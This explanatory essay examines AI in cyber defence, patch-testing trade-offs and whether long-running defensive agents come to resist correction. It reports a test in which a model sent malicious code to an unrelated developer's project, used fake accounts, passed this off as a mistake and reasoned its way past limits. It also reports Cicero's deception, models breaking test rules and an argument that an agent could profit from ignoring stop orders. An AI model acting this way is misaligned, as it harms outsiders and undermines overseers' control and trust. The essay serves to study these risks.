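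The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), found only an indirect link between AI and the outages. Organisations are racing to install repairs for flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the National Security Agency's outage, but that was only one of several. The government and the companies reported no evidence that the outages were connected to each other or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft ruled out AI as the source of its own.

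An organisation that tests a repair before installing it has to compare the risk of waiting with the risk of breaking something. Testing is worthwhile if:

reduction in the chance of an outage × cost of an outage > chance of an attack while waiting × cost of an attack

Suppose testing a repair for five days would cut the chance of a $1 million outage from 3% to 1%, saving $20,000 on average. If the daily chance of a $50 million break-in through the flaw is one in 1,000, waiting five days costs about $250,000 on average, and the organisation should install the repair at once. If the daily chance is one in 100,000, waiting costs only $2,500, and it should test first.

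Installing every repair overnight, suggested near the start as a possible alternative to strategy, would therefore be wasteful and sometimes harmful. The right choice depends on what attackers are likely to do, which changes when they learn about a flaw. This still requires only modest adaptation, because an organisation can write the comparison down as a rule and have staff update the estimates each morning. Such a rule is not enough when repairs interact, for example when the only engineers who understand a hospital's old scanners are also replacing its encryption.

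### What defenders let AI do without approval

Defenders have given AI the most freedom in finding flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic launched a free scanner that sends reports, without human review, to open-source maintainers who have signed up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human review of findings had become the bottleneck.

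The maintainers still decide what to do with the reports. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a check of 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. Professional testers judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. By contrast, VulnCheck says curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as minor and had nine still to assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the scanner can misunderstand a project's security assumptions, so a report may describe the code correctly and still be wrong about the danger.

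AI may write repairs, but it usually may not release them without human approval. Anthropic's *Claude Security* promises customers that "Nothing ships without your approval." This caution is reasonable because a repair can introduce a new flaw, and The Hacker News cites warnings from the security firms 1Password and Veracode that AI-written repairs sometimes do. DARPA's contest allowed full autonomy, but the only penalty for a bad repair was lost points.

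For many years, spam filters have blocked messages and antivirus programs have isolated files without human approval, because asking a person each time would be too slow and a mistake is usually easy to reverse. Mistakes are harder to undo when an action affects millions of machines at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The trouble came from releasing the update everywhere before trying it on a small group, not from an AI making strategic decisions.

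Defenders could give AI more authority in the same gradual way. An AI might isolate a laptop without asking but need permission to disconnect a hospital. It might also release a repair to 1% of machines and stop if any fail. This is a version of the advance approval that Drexler suggests. Attackers could still focus on whatever the rules don't cover.

People also control which defenders may use the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for approved security teams. The Hacker News reports that in one evaluation, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked 46 of 50 tasks at the most basic level. At the next level, meant for teams that test defences by attacking them with permission, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34. So defenders who want AI to search for gaps the way a real attacker would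 have to use a model that can carry out attacks. The permission covers only the systems the defender has chosen to test, but the AI might go beyond them. In July 2026, a Claude model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

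## Does adaptive planning bring dangerous goals?

The model in that test, Claude Mythos 5, seems to have attacked a stranger's project to finish an exercise. According to the danger premise, an AI able to plan a long defence will have a more lasting kind of goal-directedness, the kind that makes misalignment dangerous. But "goal-directed" covers several properties, and a system can have some without the others.

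### Four properties

A system may *search over plans*, comparing courses of action by their predicted results. It may have a *long horizon*. It may *choose by outcomes in the wider world*, so that its actions depend on what it predicts will happen to people, machines and institutions. It may also *persist against correction*, pursuing an outcome even when the people responsible for the system try to stop or change it.

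A program that plots a space probe's ten-year route searches through long-term plans, but does nothing if the engineers discard the route. A share-trading program acts on the wider world and may plan only seconds ahead. A computer worm can survive its victims' attempts to delete it without comparing any plans.

| Property | Chess engine in a match | Bounded security service | Long-running defensive agent |
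|---|---|---|---|
| Searches over plans | Yes, in great depth | A little, among possible repairs | Yes |
| Long horizon | To the end of the game | Minutes or hours | Months or years |
| Chooses by outcomes in the wider world | No, only by positions on the board | Narrowly, by whether one repair works | Yes, including how attackers and colleagues will react |
| Persists against correction | No | No, if cancelling the job ends it | Depends on its training |

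Running a long defence involves the first three properties but not the fourth, resistance to correction, since any sensible operator would prefer a defender that stops on request. The fourth also matters most for safety. A misaligned agent that stops when ordered can still do harm before anyone notices, but its operators can then retrain it, which they may not be able to do if it resists. The danger premise therefore depends largely on whether training an AI to do the job also makes it resist correction.

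### Genuine and forged orders to stop

There is a good argument that adaptive planning would bring dangerous goals. Attackers will try to stop the defensive agent, mislead it, or send it orders in its operators' names, so developers will train it to keep working through interference. But a genuine order to stop is also interference, and obeying it makes the agent less likely to achieve what its training rewarded. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. A defensive agent would also have had years of practice at resisting attempts to switch it off.

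Suppose 90% of the stop orders an agent receives in training come from attackers, and its test for forgeries is wrong 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 orders, 100 are genuine, and 95 of those pass the test. The other 900 are forgeries, and 45 of those pass, so about a third of the orders that pass are forged. If obeying a forged order does more than about 2.1 times as much damage as ignoring a genuine one, an agent that looks only at results will do best by ignoring every stop order, including those that pass.

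The reply is that recognising legitimate authority is a separate ability, which developers can train and test. A good bank clerk resists fraudsters and still does what the manager asks. Engineers can also spare the agent most of this judgement by requiring a digital signature on each order. If one forgery in a million passes, the damage ratio in the example rises from 2.1 to about 110,000, and the agent has almost no reason to doubt a signed order.

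Attackers can steal a signing key or deceive the person who holds it, so an agent that always obeys signed orders is only as secure as its chain of command. Its developers could let it disobey when it suspects the key was stolen, but then it could also convince itself of a theft that never happened and disobey legitimate orders.

A signature proves only who sent an order to stop. A better test for forgeries would not make the agent comply when it predicts that complying will lose the contest. Developers can reward compliance directly, but genuine orders to stop are rare in ordinary work, so developers would have to add many to the training.

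An experiment could show which side is right. Developers would train several copies of a defensive agent, giving each a different amount of practice against interference but the same amount at obeying its operators. They would then send genuine stop orders at awkward moments, such as an hour before a long plan pays off. If the copies that are best at resisting attackers are also the least likely to obey these orders, persistence weakens obedience. If all the copies obey equally well, the two abilities are separate.

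The test would have to be large, and the agents would have to be unable to recognise it as a test. By a common rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that the agents disobey fewer than one order in 1,000 would take about 3,000 orders, all obeyed.

### Soares on long tasks

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI to be persistent even without opponents. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviorist sense. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges,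 crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Long tasks in a large and surprising world are full of obstacles, so an AI that completes them has to keep returning to its target. Soares therefore thinks that being good at such tasks is more or less the same as behaving as if one wants things, a connection he calls almost tautological.

He also claims, though he admits he offers even less argument for it, that the AI's target need not be the one its developers trained for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want good food and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. An AI that is very good at getting around obstacles would then treat its developers as another obstacle if they discovered it had the wrong target and tried to shut it down.

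Some evidence suggests that more adaptable models are also better at longer tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes small tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. But better models tend to do better at most things, and the tests did not measure whether a model lets people correct it.

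Paul Christiano objected in the comments that Soares was switching between two meanings of "want". If someone asks a language model how to achieve X, it will suggest ways around each obstacle, but it will drop X if they ask about Y instead. Arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't redirect or test for. Christiano did expect more powerful systems to want things, but he thought the most likely cause was training that rewards a system across many situations, not the length of its tasks. A system trained this way may come to want the reward or something that usually goes with it. Another commenter replied that whether an AI has wants is a separate question from whether people can see and control them. That seems right, but the danger premise depends on the answers to both.

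A third commenter compared the language-model agents of 2023 to a short-sighted employee whose manager thinks about the long term. People had written the instructions and the surrounding program that kept the agent on task, so the model itself, the part nobody understood, didn't need a lasting goal. The commenter conceded that this would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning, so the comparison is less reassuring than it was in 2023.

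Byrnes later reviewed the essay and voted against including it in a collection of the year's best, partly because he found its main point obvious, though he agreed with it. The lack of drive that reassures people who worry about AI also frustrates people who want an AI to found companies, and efforts to fix it are making progress. He listed three possible solutions. An AI could want to finish its task but want even more to act with integrity. Developers could design its desires so that turning on its operators never looks attractive, though he doubted that the known methods were practical. People could also decline to build such systems and keep humans involved.

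Soares makes a good case that enemies will find it hard to divert a long-running defender, but he does not show that its operators will find it hard to stop. An AI whose strongest goal is to follow its operators' current wishes would not treat a stop order as an obstacle.

### Strategy without a single strategist

In 2023 Drexler proposed the *open agency model*, a way to get long-term strategy without building a long-term strategist. Several AI models propose plans. Others, preferably with different training, criticise the proposals and predict their effects. People choose a plan, and bounded agents carry out its steps. Other models then assess the results before the next round of proposals. Each component's job ends with a document, a score or a finished step. A Scientist AI could be one of the models that judge the proposals or results.

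Drexler would prevent the components from conspiring by making proposers compete, rewarding critics for finding flaws, and giving the critics no memory of earlier rounds. He also acknowledged that a single general language model could do far more than he had expected in his 2019 report, which made general agents easier to build and their development likely.

An open agency as a whole can resist attackers as persistently as any agent, and in Soares's sense of "want", it wants to keep them out. But unlike an agent, it stops after finishing its current steps if the people who choose its plans choose none, and no component has a reason to bypass them. This protection lasts only as long as people actually make the choice.

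The judges can make harmful plans much rarer. A defence that makes 14 decisions a day will make about 10,000 in two years. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, about ten will be harmful, and judges who miss 5% of those will let through an average of 0.5. The risk rises if the proposer can revise a rejected plan and try again. If each of 20 versions has an independent 5% chance of getting past the judges, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Ending the search after one rejection would prevent this, but would also discard many good plans that needed a small correction.

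An obvious disadvantage of an open agency is that it responds more slowly than an agent that acts alone. If an intruder needs an hour to copy a hospital's records, an agent that acts alone within ten minutes saves five-sixths of them, while an open agency that takes 90 minutes to propose, judge, approve and act saves none, unless people have approved the response in advance.

The loss of skill is less visible. An agent that has fought the same attackers for six months may have learned things about their habits that it never wrote down, while a critic with no memory starts each day without that knowledge. Better records would help, but components that remember and share more also become more like the single agent the design was meant to avoid.

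Another design keeps one planner but gives it no objective beyond its latest instruction. A chess engine used for analysis already works this way, finding White's best move and then Black's without favoring either side. An order to stop replaces such a planner's old objective instead of obstructing it.

Soares objects to planners that only answer questions. He argues that no planner can write out a whole plan in advance in a large and chaotic world, because the plan would need a branch for every surprise. A useful answer will therefore tell people either to run some other reasoning system as events unfold or to keep reporting back for the next step. In both cases, he says, something is steering events in real time, and that is what needs to be aligned. Several commenters replied that a system asked each day for the best next step may aim only to give a good answer that day.

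One commenter suggested training the AI by having a person review each hour of its work on a six-month project and rate how promising it looked, without waiting for the result. With continuous work, that would give the AI about 4,400 ratings instead of a single score at the end. But it would learn to take steps whose value a reviewer can see within the hour. Defenders sometimes do better by leaving an intruder on a decoy machine for a week to learn the intruder's methods, and such a plan could get poor ratings until it produced results. The commenter accepted that the loss in performance might be large. A planner that obeys its latest instruction also needs to know whose instructions count, which brings back the problem of forged orders.

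### Cicero

Meta built an early AI that planned against people while negotiating with them. The program, Cicero, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and then all move at once. Their promises are not binding. Meta's paper *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes a division of labour a little like Drexler's. A planning module predicted what each player would do and chose moves for Cicero and for the ally it was addressing. A language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 online games, wrote messages to match those moves. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

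Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people. It scored an average of 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' 12.4%, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

The researchers called Cicero largely honest, because its messages were meant to match what it planned to do at the time. But Cicero kept replanning during the conversation, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and break it minutes later. Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued in *AI Deception* (2024) that it had also deceived people deliberately. In one game, playing as France, it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England that it would help defend that sea, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. A change of mind doesn't explain this well, because the agreement with Germany came before the promise to England. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*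 (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games and found that Cicero won mainly through tactics and was still poor at deception and persuasion.

Cicero searched over plans, but every outcome it planned for was in a board game, and it had no way to resist its developers. Meta's researchers also noted that it considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model their effect on its relationships later in the game. Cicero therefore provides little evidence about long-term goals. It does show that an adaptive planner can break promises to people without having such goals, and that separating the planner from the component that wrote its messages did not prevent this.

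### The July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could attack a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

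In the worst case, the model tried permitted methods first and, when they failed, treated an unrelated developer's software project as part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press for approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that another developer warned that the code was malicious. The model passed the problem off as an honest mistake and tried again, stopping only when the run reached its limit on text. Nobody accepted the code, and AISI found no real harm.

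Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once the notes contained about four of these, the model usually said, when they asked it separately, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking, even with all 16 in its notes. When they then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

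This result is relevant to the dispute over stop orders. Knowing that the attack was wrong made no measurable difference to what the model did, so testing whether an AI can recognise a limit does not show that it will respect one. An explicit prohibition made a large difference, which supports the view that developers can train obedience separately. But three failures in 25 is still far too many for an agent in charge of a hospital's network. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would usually put such a rule in their instructions rather than in the model's notes, where it might have less effect.

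They also found that the model often gave bad reasons for believing that the developer was simulated, for example that the project used AI coding tools. Every clearly invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured it because it helps models finish tasks. Motivated reasoning is also a problem for the judges in an open agency, which would have to check the facts for themselves. Anthropic found that one of its own monitors would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

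To see how common such behaviour is, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
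| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 mean different things, since GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected to fail. Opus 5.5 had 300 runs, so by the rule of thumb its true rate in such scenarios could be as high as 1%. Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but GPT-6 Astra did worse than OpenAI's earlier models. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

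XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement in the Claude models, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. If better training explains the improvement, then the improvement is good evidence that a capable agent can learn to respect limits, but if test awareness explains it, the table shows little about how the newer models would behave in a real contest.

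Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably trying to complete its assigned task, though they say motives are hard to establish. The incident is therefore strong evidence that the model persists within a task, but weak evidence that it has any goal beyond it. This distinction is less reassuring for a defender that runs for a long time. An AI that will do almost anything to finish its task is a limited danger when the task takes an afternoon, but if the task is to keep attackers out for two years, the same fault would look much like a long-term goal.

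Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to hide evidence or work with other agents in the company's own, separate incidents. The company thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But a defensive agent that attacks its own side's systems to find gaps would be doing that kind of work.

### Cheating within a task

AI models often break the rules of a task. AISI found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability. It counted any case in which a model left the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

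An automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so AISI treats its results as lower bounds. The Decoder also reports AISI's warning that cheating could have worse consequences even if it becomes no more frequent, because more capable models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. Even a low rate would add up over a long defence. If 1,000 tasks each carried a 1% chance of cheating, an operator should expect about ten incidents.

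AISI's tests count what a model does in a single run. A long-term goal would show up across runs, for example if an agent kept secret access for later use or tried to prevent its own replacement. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of real cases and test results, comes closer to measuring this. In 25 of its incidents an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved an agent effectively disabling its monitors or erasing the evidence. According to the catalogue, surviving a determined effort to shut them down is also well beyond these agents' observed abilities. These findings are reassuring about the damage today's agents could do, but they don't rule out long-term goals, because an agent that wanted to survive a shutdown but couldn't would have little reason to reveal that goal.
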